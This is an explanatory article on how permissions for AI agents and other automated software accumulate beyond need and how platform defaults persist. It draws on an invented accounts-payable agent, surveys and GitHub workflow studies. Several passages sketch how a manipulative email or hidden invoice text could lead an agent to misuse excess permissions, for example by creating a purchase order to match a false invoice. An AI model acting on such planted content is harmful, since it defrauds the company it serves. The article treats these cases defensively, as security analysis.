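# Permission accumulation and unrevisited defaults in access controls for automated software agents

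## Permissions, service identities and the rule of least privilege

In computer security, access control determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which data and services. Much of the software it covers runs unattended, including nightly scripts, links between business systems and, more recently, AI agents, in which a language model chooses which tools to call to reach a goal. All of this software uses permissions that a person granted or a platform supplied by default. Permission accumulation, or permission creep, is the growth of those permissions beyond what the work requires. An unrevisited default is a setting that took effect because nobody chose another and that nobody has examined since.

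### An accounts-payable agent

The following example is invented and continues in later sections. A wholesale company sets up an AI agent to help its accounts-payable team, which pays suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, looks up the supplier, compares the bank details on the invoice with those on file and drafts a payment, which a clerk checks and releases. At launch the agent has permission to read the invoice mailbox, read supplier records and draft payments, but not to change a supplier's bank details or release money.

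Each of these rights is a permission, meaning the right to perform one operation on one resource. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) represents a permission as a pair of operation and resource. This is useful because either half can be too broad. An agent might hold the wrong operation, such as changing supplier records when it only has to read them, or the right operation on too many resources, such as reading every mailbox in the company.

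A grant is a decision that gives an identity one or more permissions. In the example, the finance manager made the grant by approving a request. The administrator who carried it out could have given the agent each permission separately, or put the permissions into a role (a named bundle such as "invoice drafter") and assigned the role to the agent. Roles save work, but when someone later adds a permission to a role, every identity with that role gets it. A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets its holder use an identity's permissions. Many tokens carry a scope, a label specifying which operations and resources the token covers.

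### One request, step by step

Applications once commonly stored a user's password to fetch that user's data. As *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains, this gave the application far more access than it needed, and the user could not cut off one application without changing the password, which cut off all the others too. OAuth, now the usual standard for this purpose, replaces the password with an access token that has its own scope and lifetime.

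Suppose an invoice arrives from a packaging supplier, and the agent has to find the bank details on file.

1. The language model produces a structured request to look up the supplier. The model itself contacts nothing. The program around it, the runtime, carries out the call.
2. The runtime proves its identity to an authorization server, the company's token-issuing service, and asks for a token with the scope "read supplier records".
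3. The authorization server checks the identity and what the company has granted to it, and issues a token that expires after, say, an hour.
4. The runtime sends the request to the supplier database with the token attached.
5. The database server checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this database, and that its scope covers the operation. It can also apply rules of its own, such as a block on suppliers in a legal dispute.
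6. The server returns the record or refuses.

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Its access rules, *Authorization* (2026), prescribe the web error codes for refusing a request, with 401 for a missing or invalid token and 403 for insufficient permissions. If the agent tried to change the supplier's bank details at launch, it would get a 403. The two codes roughly match the distinction in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) between authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it asks.

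*Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that a scope limits what an application may do for a user, but the server that holds the resource still decides each request. A scope also doesn't specify the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the case of an agent with a $500 limit whose user asks it to pay $100; the limit would also allow it to pay $499. Similarly, the accounts-payable agent's scope for drafting payments covers both the correct draft to the packaging supplier and a draft for ten times the amount to somebody else.

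### Whose authority the agent uses

The company in the example gave its agent its own service identity (also called a "non-human identity"), which is an account for software rather than a person. Hardt's standard provides a flow for this case, in which a program obtains a token on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement with the authorization server. With a separate identity, each grant and log entry belongs to one holder, and the company can shut the agent off without stopping anything else.

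A quicker way to give an agent access is to reuse an existing service account. Suppose a company runs a nightly script that copies invoices into the ledger, through an account that can read and write the whole accounting system. A developer could paste that account's key into the agent's configuration. The agent would then hold every permission ever granted to the script, and the logs would not distinguish the agent's actions from the script's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents run this way take on the worst properties of service accounts, namely long-lived credentials and standing permissions (ones that stay valid until someone removes them) that nobody reviews. It adds that an agent is riskier than a script because it chooses its actions at run time from inputs the developer never saw. A script will leave an unused write permission unused until someone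 changes or subverts its code, whereas a persuasive email may be enough to make an agent use it.

Alternatively, a clerk can sign in and delegate access to the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program obtains tokens by impersonation or by delegation. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a delegated token as naming the user and the agent in separate fields, so that the receiving server can verify both. The agent's rights cannot exceed the clerk's, so an agent acting for someone who may not release payments cannot release them either. But a clerk typically has access to much that is unrelated to invoices, and the agent gets that access too unless the scopes are narrow. Work that continues after the clerk logs off may also depend on a refresh token, a separate credential that the program uses to obtain new access tokens.

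These arrangements can be combined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that an agent have its own short-lived identity and carry a delegation that names the person, the task and an expiry time.

All of them have to cope with a separation of parties. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who asked, the agent that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. This brings back an old problem, the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. For example, if a warehouse worker emails the accounts-payable agent to ask for a supplier's bank details, the agent might disclose them even though the supplier database would have refused the worker.

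### What a tool server adds

In the steps above, the runtime contacted the supplier database directly. AI agents often go through a tool server instead, a program that offers operations and often holds the credentials for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between the agent and the tool server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical deployment as a user, a host application, one or more clients, tool servers and authorization servers, with databases and other services behind them.

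The agent calls the tool server with one token, and the tool server calls the accounting system with another credential. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires the tool server to reject tokens that were not meant for it and to use a separate token for any service it calls. The rule is sound because a token for one service could otherwise give access to another. As a result, however, the accounting system checks the tool server's credential rather than the agent's, and what that credential can access depends on whoever set up the tool server.

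That person often supplied one fixed key. The blog post *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, November 2025) showed that the official tool servers of Grafana (monitoring), GitHub (code hosting) and Stripe (payments) each took a single token or key from their configuration. Parkinson and colleagues work out that an older type of GitHub personal token with the broad "repo" scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access. The agent needs only two read tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

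Suppose the wholesale company buys a ready-made tool server for its accounting system. The server offers every operation in the system, holds a key that permits all of them, and checks only that the agent's token is valid. The agent's written instructions mention only looking up suppliers and drafting payments. The agent can still change bank details and release payments, although nobody granted it either permission. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the language model to an untrusted user of a computer, and its tools to the system calls through which such a user reaches protected functions. On that view, instructions to the model are guidance that later text can override, so limits have to be enforced outside the model.

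### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the standard for judging such arrangements. Two of its eight design principles apply directly to permission accumulation and defaults.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can do only what its permissions allow. Saltzer and Schroeder add that when fewer programs hold a privilege, auditors have fewer to examine after someone misuses it. If a payment goes to a fraudulent account, for example, the wholesale company has to look at every identity that could have altered the bank details.

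The principle of fail-safe defaults concerns the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, hold that "the default situation is lack of access" and that a system should then identify the conditions under which it permits access. They argue that mistakes are noticed sooner under this rule. If an administrator forgets to give the agent permission to read supplier records, the first invoice fails, someone complains, and the administrator fixes it the same day. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, and the administrator forgets to list the release of payments, nothing fails. The agent drafts its payments as before, and the omission can last for years.

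The first principle limits how many permissions an identity holds, and the second governs what happens when no one has made a decision. A company can satisfy one and break the other. It may refuse everything by default and still grant far too many permissions by approving requests one at a time. Or it may start an agent with a modest set of permissions under a rule such as "everything except deletion", so the agent can issue refunds as soon as the software vendor adds refunds to the product.

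Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. With AI agents, the difficulty is in defining "the job". The accounts-payable agent's job is fairly stable, but a general-purpose coding assistant may have to read one repository now and write to another in ten minutes. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a single set of permissions wide enough for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any one task requires. Pirch and colleagues would therefore attach permissions to individual skills, tools and tasks, so that a skill that fetches the weather, for example, would have no access to private email.

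### Granted, effective, used and needed

The question "What permissions does this agent have?" has more than one correct answer. The table lists four for the accounts-payable agent with the ready-made tool server.

| Permissions | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | What someone decided to give the identity | Read the invoice mailbox, read supplier records, draft payments |
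| Effective | Everything the identity can cause to happen, directly or through credentials and tools within its reach | All of these, plus changing bank details and releasing payments |
| Used | What the identity did during some period | Read the mailbox, read every supplier record, drafted payments |
| Needed | What its present work cannot do without | Read the mailbox, read the records of suppliers who send invoices, draft payments to them |

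The term "effective permissions" follows Parkinson and colleagues, who define an agent's effective authority at a given moment. The time matters because adding a key to the tool server changes what the agent can do without any new grant to the agent. An agent's granted permissions can also exceed its effective ones. For example, a delegated token with a scope for releasing payments has no effect if the clerk it acts for isn't allowed to release them.

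An excess permission is one that an identity holds but does not need for its present work. Because need is hard to observe, some measurements count a permission as excess if the logs do not show its use. This method counts some needed permissions as excess and misses some that are used but not needed. The next section discusses the very large figures it produces.

Suppose the administrator looks at the logs for March to May. The company's insurer sends one invoice a year, in January, so the logs contain no draft payment to it, and the permission to draft one looks unnecessary. If the administrator removes it, the mistake won't show until next January, when the premium goes unpaid.

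The same logs show that every morning the agent fetched all 3,000 supplier records and searched them, although it could have looked up each supplier by number. On a day with forty invoices it needed at most forty records, but the logs record all 3,000 as used. If hidden text in an invoice induced the agent to look up another supplier's bank details, the logs would record that as use too, even though nobody at the company needed the lookup.

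An agent's logs record how it did its work, but they can't establish which permissions it needed, because a permission is necessary only if no acceptable way of doing the work remains without it. An engineer can partly work out what a conventional script needs by reading its code, which fixes in advance the calls it can make. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that an agent composes its plan as it goes, and that different plans for the same goal may touch different resources. They also want evaluators to examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible, as well as the agent's observed behaviour. The accounts-payable agent has never tried to release a payment, so its logs would look the same whether or not it could.

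Parkinson and colleagues propose an audit that identifies the temporary permissions an agent keeps requesting and suggests that the owner make them permanent. The audit also suggests removing permanent permissions that the agent doesn't use. They treat recurrent use as evidence of need, but not as evidence that permanent possession is safe. Recurrent use can overstate need, however, as when an agent downloads the whole supplier list every morning but needs only forty records. The proposal leaves the decision to the owner, who would have to know that forty records were enough.

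## How permissions accumulate and how large the excess becomes

The accounts-payable agent has three permissions at launch and fifty by the end of its first year. Nobody at the company decided that it should have fifty; people added each new one to solve a problem someone had that day.

### Repairing an "access denied" error

In March the company starts buying from abroad, and the agent's first foreign invoice fails with a 403 error because the agent can't read the accounting system's separate register of foreign suppliers. The administrator could grant only the missing permission, but would first have to identify it. Instead, the administrator assigns a ready-made role, "supplier administrator", whose fifteen permissions include reading the foreign register and changing a supplier's bank details. The invoice then goes through. The agent already had one of the fifteen permissions, reading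 domestic suppliers, so it has gained fourteen when it needed only one.

Xu and colleagues (2017) studied repairs of this kind in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, using cases from online forums and mailing lists for system administrators. Many of the insecure repairs came from trial and error. The administrators didn't understand exactly why the system had refused the request, so they loosened settings until it succeeded. Xu and colleagues blame poor feedback from the software for much of this. In *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis*, Shen (2022) cites their study as finding that in 38.1% of the cases, the change that ended the refusal also granted too much access.

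That rate applies only to problems discussed online. Administrators probably take their harder cases to a forum, so everyday repairs may go wrong less often. But someone who fixes an access denial on the first try by granting an overly broad role has no reason to post about it.

Shen examined what five widely used server programs, including the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database, log when they refuse access. Under default settings, 14% to 65% of the places in the code where a program refuses access logged nothing, depending on the program. Many of the existing messages left out the requester, the operation or the resource. In PostgreSQL, 74% omitted the requester and 65% the operation. Apache had a single generic message for refusals that could stem from the request method, the client's network address or an environment variable. The missing details were usually available, since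 for 71% to 100% of the messages the same function already contained relevant information.

Shen's tool SecLog scans source code for these places and identifies what a useful log message should include. In a trial, 32 system administrators worked on six real access problems. They made 27 insecure repairs with the original logs and one with the improved logs. The improved logs also cut diagnosis time by 64%.

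A clearer message still leaves the administrator to work out a repair, so Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) built *Multiview*, a tool that proposes repairs. In a copy of the system, Multiview switches access checks off and on and retries the refused request to find the rules that caused the refusal. It then tries changes to those rules, keeps the ones that allow the request, and discards any that grants more access than another working change. For each remaining change, it replays other users' requests and lists who else would gain access. The administrator then chooses which change to apply.

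Eleven working professionals and nine graduate students tested Multiview on five problems. They made an insecure repair in 22 of 50 attempts without its report and in one of 50 with it. In one problem Shen describes, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's admissions applications, and seven of the ten participants without the report fixed this insecurely. The most common mistake was to add the student to the admissions officers' group, which can also read files such as financial records. In another problem, the error message was fairly precise, but three participants searched for it online and copied a command that opened the directories to every user of the machine.

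These were small trials on prepared problems, but the differences are too large to dismiss. Multiview is harder to apply to the wholesale company's case because each program's developers have to supply the code that lets Multiview read and change that program's rules, and few accounting software vendors have a reason to write it. Even for the eight systems that Shen and colleagues covered, Multiview diagnosed only 89 of 112 real failures.

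The same team observes that users report refusals but rarely notice or complain about permissions they shouldn't have, an asymmetry that underlies the principle of fail-safe defaults. Automated tests also tend to miss excess permissions. Xiang (2021), in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation*, points out that most methods for finding configuration errors look for crashes, exceptions or slow performance, and an excess permission causes none of these.

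The difficulty affects cloud services as well as older server software. According to the Internet Society's summary of a review of 251,000 Stack Overflow posts on security and privacy, usability failures and insufficient support are among the main causes of cloud configuration errors.

### Who decides and who implements

The administrator assigned the supplier role without knowing exactly what the agent was supposed to do, and the finance manager, who did know, had never seen the fifteen permissions.

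*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) found the same split in interviews with 13 professionals at five organisations. It distinguishes policy makers, who decide who should have access, from policy implementers, who change the settings. The implementers' largest problem was knowing which changes to make and when. The policy makers knew what they wanted but had little or no ability to see the current settings.

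Eleven of the 13 also worked alongside at least one colleague who could change the same settings. A network administrator called Ralf in the study told his colleagues to report every change to him, and said his memory was the most complete documentation the organisation had. Fred, who ran a university department's file system with about ten others, didn't try to keep track of its current state. When a request came in, he checked only that it didn't conflict with the university's general policy, which was fairly loose. An administrator who worked like Fred would not object to the supplier role, because it breaks no written rule.

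Most of these interviews were about door cards and keys, and none took place at a for-profit company. They show that the split exists and how people cope with it, but not how common it is among businesses like the wholesaler.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey about AI agents that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, conducted among 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Asked who is mainly responsible for how agents sign in and what they can access, 28% named the security team, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT. Only 9% named the team that specialises in identity and access, and another 9% said nobody was clearly responsible. A developer who sets up an agent under these conditions may well be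 both policy maker and implementer. This removes the communication gap between the two roles, but also the second person who might have questioned the grant.

### New integrations and copied roles

In June the company wants the agent to compare each invoice with the purchase order before it drafts a payment. The orders are in the warehouse system, whose vendor supplies a connector. Other customers use the connector to create orders and adjust stock, so it requests eleven permissions, and the administrator can either accept all of them or do without the connector. The agent needs only to read purchase orders, but it now holds 28 permissions.

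Permissions from different systems can also be risky in combination. The company added the comparison to catch invoices for goods that nobody ordered, but the connector lets the agent create purchase orders as well as read them. Someone who manipulated the agent through an email could have it create an order to match a false invoice, which would then pass the new check. Neither the accounting system's administrator nor the warehouse system's administrator would notice anything odd, because each sees only the permissions in their own system.

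Agents often work across several systems in this way. In Baron's survey, 56% of organisations reported agents that interact with internal applications, 49% with externally hosted software and 44% with cloud infrastructure. Most respondents (79%) agreed that agents create new access routes that are hard to monitor.

In September the company builds a second agent, for staff expense claims. The developer copies the invoice agent's permissions, because that agent works, and adds two more for the expenses system, so the new agent starts with thirty. It can change suppliers' bank details because the invoice agent received that permission after a foreign invoice failed in March.

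Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) describes a similar habit of cloning permissions from a development environment into production. It recommends using the clone "only as a starting point" and then trimming it. This advice is good but easy to neglect, because the copied role works from the first day and the developer can regard the job as finished before trimming begins. If a third team later copies the expenses agent, it will also copy any permissions that agent has gained since.

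### Shared accounts and inherited access

In November a developer writes a nightly script that reconciles bank statements with the ledger. A new service identity would take a week to approve, so the developer lets the script use the invoice agent's account. The administrator adds the 22 permissions the script still needs, which brings the account's total to 50.

A shared account must hold every permission that any of its programs needs. In an ordinary month the agent needs five permissions: to read the mailbox, the two supplier registers and the purchase orders, and to draft payments. It now holds 45 others. The script can read the invoice mailbox and create purchase orders. Before removing a permission, an administrator must find out which programs depend on it.

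Baron asked under which identities AI agents act, and respondents could choose more than one answer:

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Convenience explains part of this. Of the respondents, 43% estimated that setting up and maintaining sign-in for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering work, and another 7% estimated more. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may then become practical shortcuts. Most organisations also seem to lack policies for creating AI identities. The figure is 78% in the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), a press release about a survey with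 another vendor, Oasis Security.

According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's. This headline figure needs correcting. In the detailed results, 32% could distinguish them very clearly, and the 68% are all the rest, which can include organisations that distinguish them reasonably well.

An AI agent can also acquire broad access without anyone adding a permission. Suppose the wholesale company has a reporting application that connects to the accounting database through a service account. The account can read and write every table, because the installation guide specified that years ago. The write access mattered little while users could only run reports through the application's screens. Then the vendor adds an assistant that answers plain-language questions by composing its own database queries. The assistant bypasses the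 screens, so it can alter records as well as read them. A monthly comparison of granted permissions would show no change, because the service account's permissions are the same as before.

Baron's results suggest that such inheritance is common. Just over half of respondents (52%) said that agents sometimes or often inherit access originally intended for a person or another system. When asked how an agent's access is typically determined, 25% answered predefined rules or automation logic, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, only 18% the agent's own permissions, and 11% a shared account. Another 4% said that nobody explicitly limits the access, and 16% were unsure.

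In the survey's best-known result, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than their tasks require (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). The respondents work in the field and are well placed to judge, although 18% of the organisations reported using no AI agents. Because the figure measures opinion, estimating how much excess access an agent holds requires counting permissions.

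### The unused share

The usual measure compares the permissions an identity used during some period with the permissions it held:

**unused share = 1 − (permissions used ÷ permissions granted)**

In October, before the script arrived, the invoice agent held 28 permissions and had used five of them in the previous 90 days. Its unused share was 1 − 5/28, or 82%.

This is sometimes a fair measure of excess, but it can change a lot while the actual danger stays the same. The table starts from the October figure and changes one thing at a time.

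| Situation | Granted | Used | Unused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in October, with 90 days of logs | 28 | 5 | 82% |
| A full year of logs, including two annual exports | 28 | 7 | 75% |
| The software vendor adds 12 operations to a wildcard grant | 40 | 5 | 88% |
| The administrator removes 16 harmless permissions | 12 | 5 | 58% |
| The nightly script joins the account | 50 | 27 | 46% |

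In every row the agent can change suppliers' bank details and does not need to.

The second row concerns the observation window, the period that the logs cover. Suppose the agent also prepares two exports for the auditors each December. Like the insurer's yearly invoice, these are easy to miss, because a 90-day window placed at random in the year has about a three in four chance of missing a job that runs on one day a year. A longer window is less likely to miss such jobs, but it also counts permissions for work the agent no longer does.

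Rare use is also unevenly spread across resources. Xiang built a tool that learns access rules from logs and tested it on records from five real systems. Public resources generally had more visitors than private ones, and in a few extreme cases people opened a private resource only once a month. Xiang acknowledges that the tool may be unable to learn the rules for such resources because the logs contain too little about them. For the same reason, the unused share is least reliable for rarely opened resources, which may be the ones a company most wants to protect. Xiang suggests having an administrator examine these cases by hand, which is reasonable as long as there are few of them.

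A wildcard grant covers everything that matches a pattern, such as every operation in the accounting system, including those the vendor adds later. In the third row, the vendor adds twelve operations and the agent's unused share rises from 82% to 88%, although nobody at the company has made a decision. The agent can now do more, so the measure should rise, but the size of the increase depends on how finely the vendor divides its product. If the vendor had released the same features as three operations, the share would have risen only to 84%.

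The measured excess depends just as much on the unit of counting. "Read supplier records" can count as one permission or as 3,000, one for each record. If each record counts separately, an agent that reads only the forty it needs has an unused share of almost 99% for this operation. An agent that downloads the whole register has an unused share of zero, so it scores better despite reading records it doesn't need.

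The measure also gives every permission the same weight. An administrator who deletes sixteen rights to view currency tables and holiday calendars lowers the share to 58%, and a manager who sees only the percentage will think the company has made good progress.

The last row is the most misleading. Adding the script to the account lowers the unused share from 82% to 46%, because the script uses all 22 of its permissions, but raises the number of permissions that the agent holds and doesn't use from 23 to 45. The logs can't show which of the two programs used a permission. A low unused share for a shared account is therefore weak evidence that any program on it holds few permissions beyond those it needs, and 43% of the organisations in Baron's survey have agents on shared accounts.

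### Microsoft's 1% and 2%

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) found that cloud identities used just 1% of the permissions granted to them. The report drew on more than 500 risk assessments and covered Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Among workload identities, Microsoft's term for those used by software, more than 80% were inactive.

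The 1% figure is so low largely because the grants were so broad. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 permissions that customers could grant across these platforms, and classed over half of all identities as "super admins", with access to every permission and every resource. A super admin that used 1% of 40,000 permissions would have performed 400 different operations. Using 50% would take 20,000, which no plausible job requires. An identity that holds every permission will therefore almost certainly leave close to 100% of them unused, however busy it is.

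Inactive identities pull the average down further. Microsoft doesn't say whether it averaged the percentage across identities or pooled all the permissions. If it averaged across identities, and 60% of them used nothing, the other 40% used about 2.5% of their permissions on average, which is still very little. The two groups need different remedies. A company can shut down an abandoned identity entirely, but somebody has to work out which permissions an active one can lose.

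Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives a figure of 2% for 2023, from a much larger base of 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. The difference between 1% and 2% doesn't show that use doubled, because rounding could exaggerate a small change and the two reports cover different sets of customers. The reports may also count different things. In the earlier one, the 40,000 are permissions that customers could grant. The later one refers to "the 51,000 permissions granted to those identities", of which 2% were used. Read literally, this means that all the customers together used about 1,000 different permissions, which is not the same as the share that a typical identity uses.

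According to the later report, the number of permissions grew by 22% in one year. An identity with a wildcard over all of them that kept using the same 400 would have gone from using just under 1% of its permissions to using 0.8%, even if neither its work nor any decision about it had changed.

Microsoft sold a product, Entra Permissions Management, that finds unused permissions and helps customers remove them, and the 2023 report ends with an invitation to try it. This gave Microsoft a reason to prefer a measure that makes almost every customer look badly overexposed, and to leave out the details that would let an outsider recalculate it, though it doesn't make the figures false. The organisations in the sample had also undergone a risk assessment and may differ from those that hadn't. The share of inactive workload identities rose from over 40% in the 2021 report to over 80% in the 2023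 report, but a different mix of customers could account for some of that rise.

The count of super admins is the most useful of these numbers as evidence of excess. It comes from the grants, so it doesn't depend on a log window or how often a rare job runs. Some identities need very wide powers, for example to recover a company's systems after a disaster, but it is hard to believe that more than half do, particularly since over 40% of the super admins were workload identities, which typically have a much narrower job than a human administrator.

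## Why default settings stay in place

Someone at the wholesale company approved or made every change that took the accounts-payable agent from three permissions to fifty. Default permissions take effect without anyone at the customer approving or changing anything. The platform creates an identity, attaches a preset list of permissions and supplies the credential, and the customer's software works. Excess permissions cause no errors, so the list stays as it was on the first day.

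The company has a grant of this sort too. It opened an organisation account on GitHub, the code-hosting service, in 2020, and this year a developer creates a repository there for the agent's code. The developer adds a workflow, a file of instructions that GitHub runs automatically, to test the code after every change. The tests only need to read the code, and they pass on the first run. But GitHub also gives the workflow an access token, and a setting from 2020 that nobody at the company has ever opened lets the token rewrite the code as well as read it. Someone who took control of the workflow might therefore be able to change what the agent does.

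### GitHub's workflow token

A workflow on GitHub Actions, the service that runs these files, consists of jobs, each a series of steps. Many steps are "actions", ready-made components that outside developers publish. GitHub issues each job a token, GITHUB_TOKEN, which stops working when the job ends. GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* warns that an action can access this token even if the workflow never passes it to the action.

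According to *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), the token's permissions cover 16 kinds of content, such as code, packages and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), with separate read and write access for most of them. If the workflow file lists any permissions, GitHub sets all the others to "none"; otherwise, the repository's default applies. The wholesale company's developer could have limited the token to reading code by adding two lines to the file.

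GitHub launched Actions in 2019 with a token that could read and write to the repository by default, except on pull requests from forks of public repositories. GitHub later let owners limit the token to reading the repository's contents, but kept read and write access as the default (GitHub, 2021).

In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues found that 99.8% of 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories were over-privileged, with read-write access instead of read-only. Hundreds of thousands of separate decisions could hardly produce a share that close to 100%, so almost nobody had changed the default. The figure is less reliable as a measure of excess permissions, because some workflows need write access, for example to publish a release.

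Moazen and colleagues came closer to measuring need. They classed a job as over-privileged if at least one step didn't use all of the job's permissions, and found this in 46.3% of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories. The true share may be much higher, because their source on what each action requires covered two or more steps in fewer than half of the jobs. The definition is strict, though. Of 39 jobs they ran, 38 met it, but only 14 did once they ignored permissions to read things that are already public.

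GitHub's workflows for AI agents can now also run on this token instead of a personal access token, according to *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows*. This is an improvement because the workflow token is short-lived and belongs to a single run, but what the agent can do during that run still depends on the token's permissions.

### Why nobody changes the setting

Vendors have a commercial reason to start customers with broad permissions. A customer whose first project works within minutes is more likely to stay than one who spends the afternoon on access errors, and if the permissions later prove harmful, the customer bears most of the damage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises automatic role creation in a toolkit for AI agents as "Instant Setup", with one command that "creates everything you need". Payment applications make a similar trade-off when they request an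 unlimited token allowance by default so that the user never has to approve another.

An owner who wants a narrower setting often can't tell what it would break. GitHub acknowledged in June 2023 that switching to read-only could break workflows that "just work" with full access. Setting permissions one workflow at a time is also risky, because a complex workflow combines several actions and may take different steps depending on whether an earlier one succeeds. Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions* (2023) adds that there is no central list of the permissions each action needs, and that few maintainers publish this information.

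GitHub responded with two tools, Monitor and Advisor, that record a workflow's requests to GitHub and recommend the minimum permissions. But they can miss requests. In tests by Moazen and colleagues, the tools didn't report the permission that two jobs needed to publish container images, so an owner who followed the advice would have stopped both jobs from publishing. Like the accounts-payable agent's logs, any tool of this kind records only what happened while it was running.

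The setting is also easy to overlook. A colleague who reviews the wholesale company's workflow file will check the lines it contains and can easily miss that it has no line setting permissions. The default that applies instead is on a separate settings page. GitHub prints each job's effective permissions in its log, but people rarely read the log of a job that succeeded.

In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) checked 382 workflows from active open-source projects against ten recommended practices, and their results fit this explanation. Of the files, 71.2% specified no permissions and 96.3% set no time limit on their jobs, which leaves GitHub's default of six hours in force. Mistakes that a developer has to type were much rarer. Only 4.7% inserted secrets directly into commands, and none combined a privileged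 trigger with code from outside contributors. The developers seem to have avoided dangers they could see in the file, while leaving out lines whose absence had no visible effect. Abrokwah and Ghaleb also say that GitHub gives the token write access to everything by default, but by then this was no longer true for new organisations.

GitHub (2023) had made that change in February, more than three years after the launch, and described the old default as "too permissive". The new read-only default applied to new enterprises, new independent organisations and new repositories in personal accounts. GitHub left existing settings unchanged for a good reason. Neither GitHub nor the workflows' owners could tell which workflows would fail, and failures would have brought complaints from customers who had changed nothing. The new default therefore applied to customers who had no workflows yet, but not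 to those who had been adding them since 2019.

The old default can also spread to new repositories, because repositories in an organisation inherit its setting. The wholesale company created its repository for the agent this year, but the organisation dates from 2020, so the new workflow gets the old permissions.

### Workflows after the 2023 correction

*Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin, 2025) followed the same 18,938 workflows from December 2022, shortly before the correction, to September 2024.

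| Permissions in the workflow file | December 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 16,036 (84.7%) | 14,192 (74.9%) |
| Specified once for the whole workflow | 1,710 (9.0%) | 2,944 (15.5%) |
| Specified for individual jobs | 1,192 (6.3%) | 1,802 (9.5%) |

All the projects were created before 2023, so the new default didn't apply to them automatically, and the improvement had to come from people editing their files. The number of workflows with no explicit permissions started at 16,036 and fell by 1,844, or 11.5%, in 21 months. If it kept falling by the same percentage every 21 months, it would take about ten years from the start to halve.

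Other security problems in the same workflows didn't improve. The number of unverified third-party actions without a fixed version rose slightly, from 16,146 to 16,439, and cases of poorly protected confidential data rose from 2,345 to 2,617. GitHub's tools and advice on permissions may explain why permissions improved when these other problems didn't, but the study can't establish the cause.

These figures also don't measure how many tokens lost permissions. A workflow file that specifies no permissions may still get a read-only token, because an owner can make that the default for the whole repository or organisation without editing the file. Files that do specify permissions may grant too many, since "write-all" is a valid entry.

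In 2023, the security company Palo Alto Networks studied the 2,000 most popular public projects that used GitHub Actions, comparing the effective permissions in their build logs with what the actions required. It found that 80% of the projects specified no permissions in their workflow files, and 86% of those had more than they needed. Among the projects that did specify permissions, 36% still granted too many.

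These percentages don't fit Palo Alto Networks' headline figure that 93% of the repositories had at least one over-permissive workflow. Combining the two groups gives only 76% (0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.36). The company may have counted workflows for one figure and repositories for another, so the gap between 86% and 36% is more informative than either number alone.

Huang and Lin's sample is also limited to open-source projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), at least 100 commits and a change within the previous month, and it excludes workflows that developers added or deleted between the two dates. It therefore omits neglected projects, where developers are least likely to revisit a default, and those projects probably improved less. Companies' private repositories could have improved more or less than the sample.

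### Default identities on other platforms

Other vendors have corrected defaults in different ways, and most of the corrections stop short of existing customers.

| Default | Preset permissions | Correction | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's default service accounts | Create and delete resources in most services | These accounts no longer receive that role automatically (2024) | Organisations created since 3 May 2024, and some from the three months before |
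| Google Cloud Build's service account | May include access to every storage bucket in the project | A different default account (2024) | New projects |
| Kubernetes service-account tokens | Those of the account, with no expiry date | Expiring tokens, and removal of old ones that nobody uses | New clusters, and existing ones after an upgrade |
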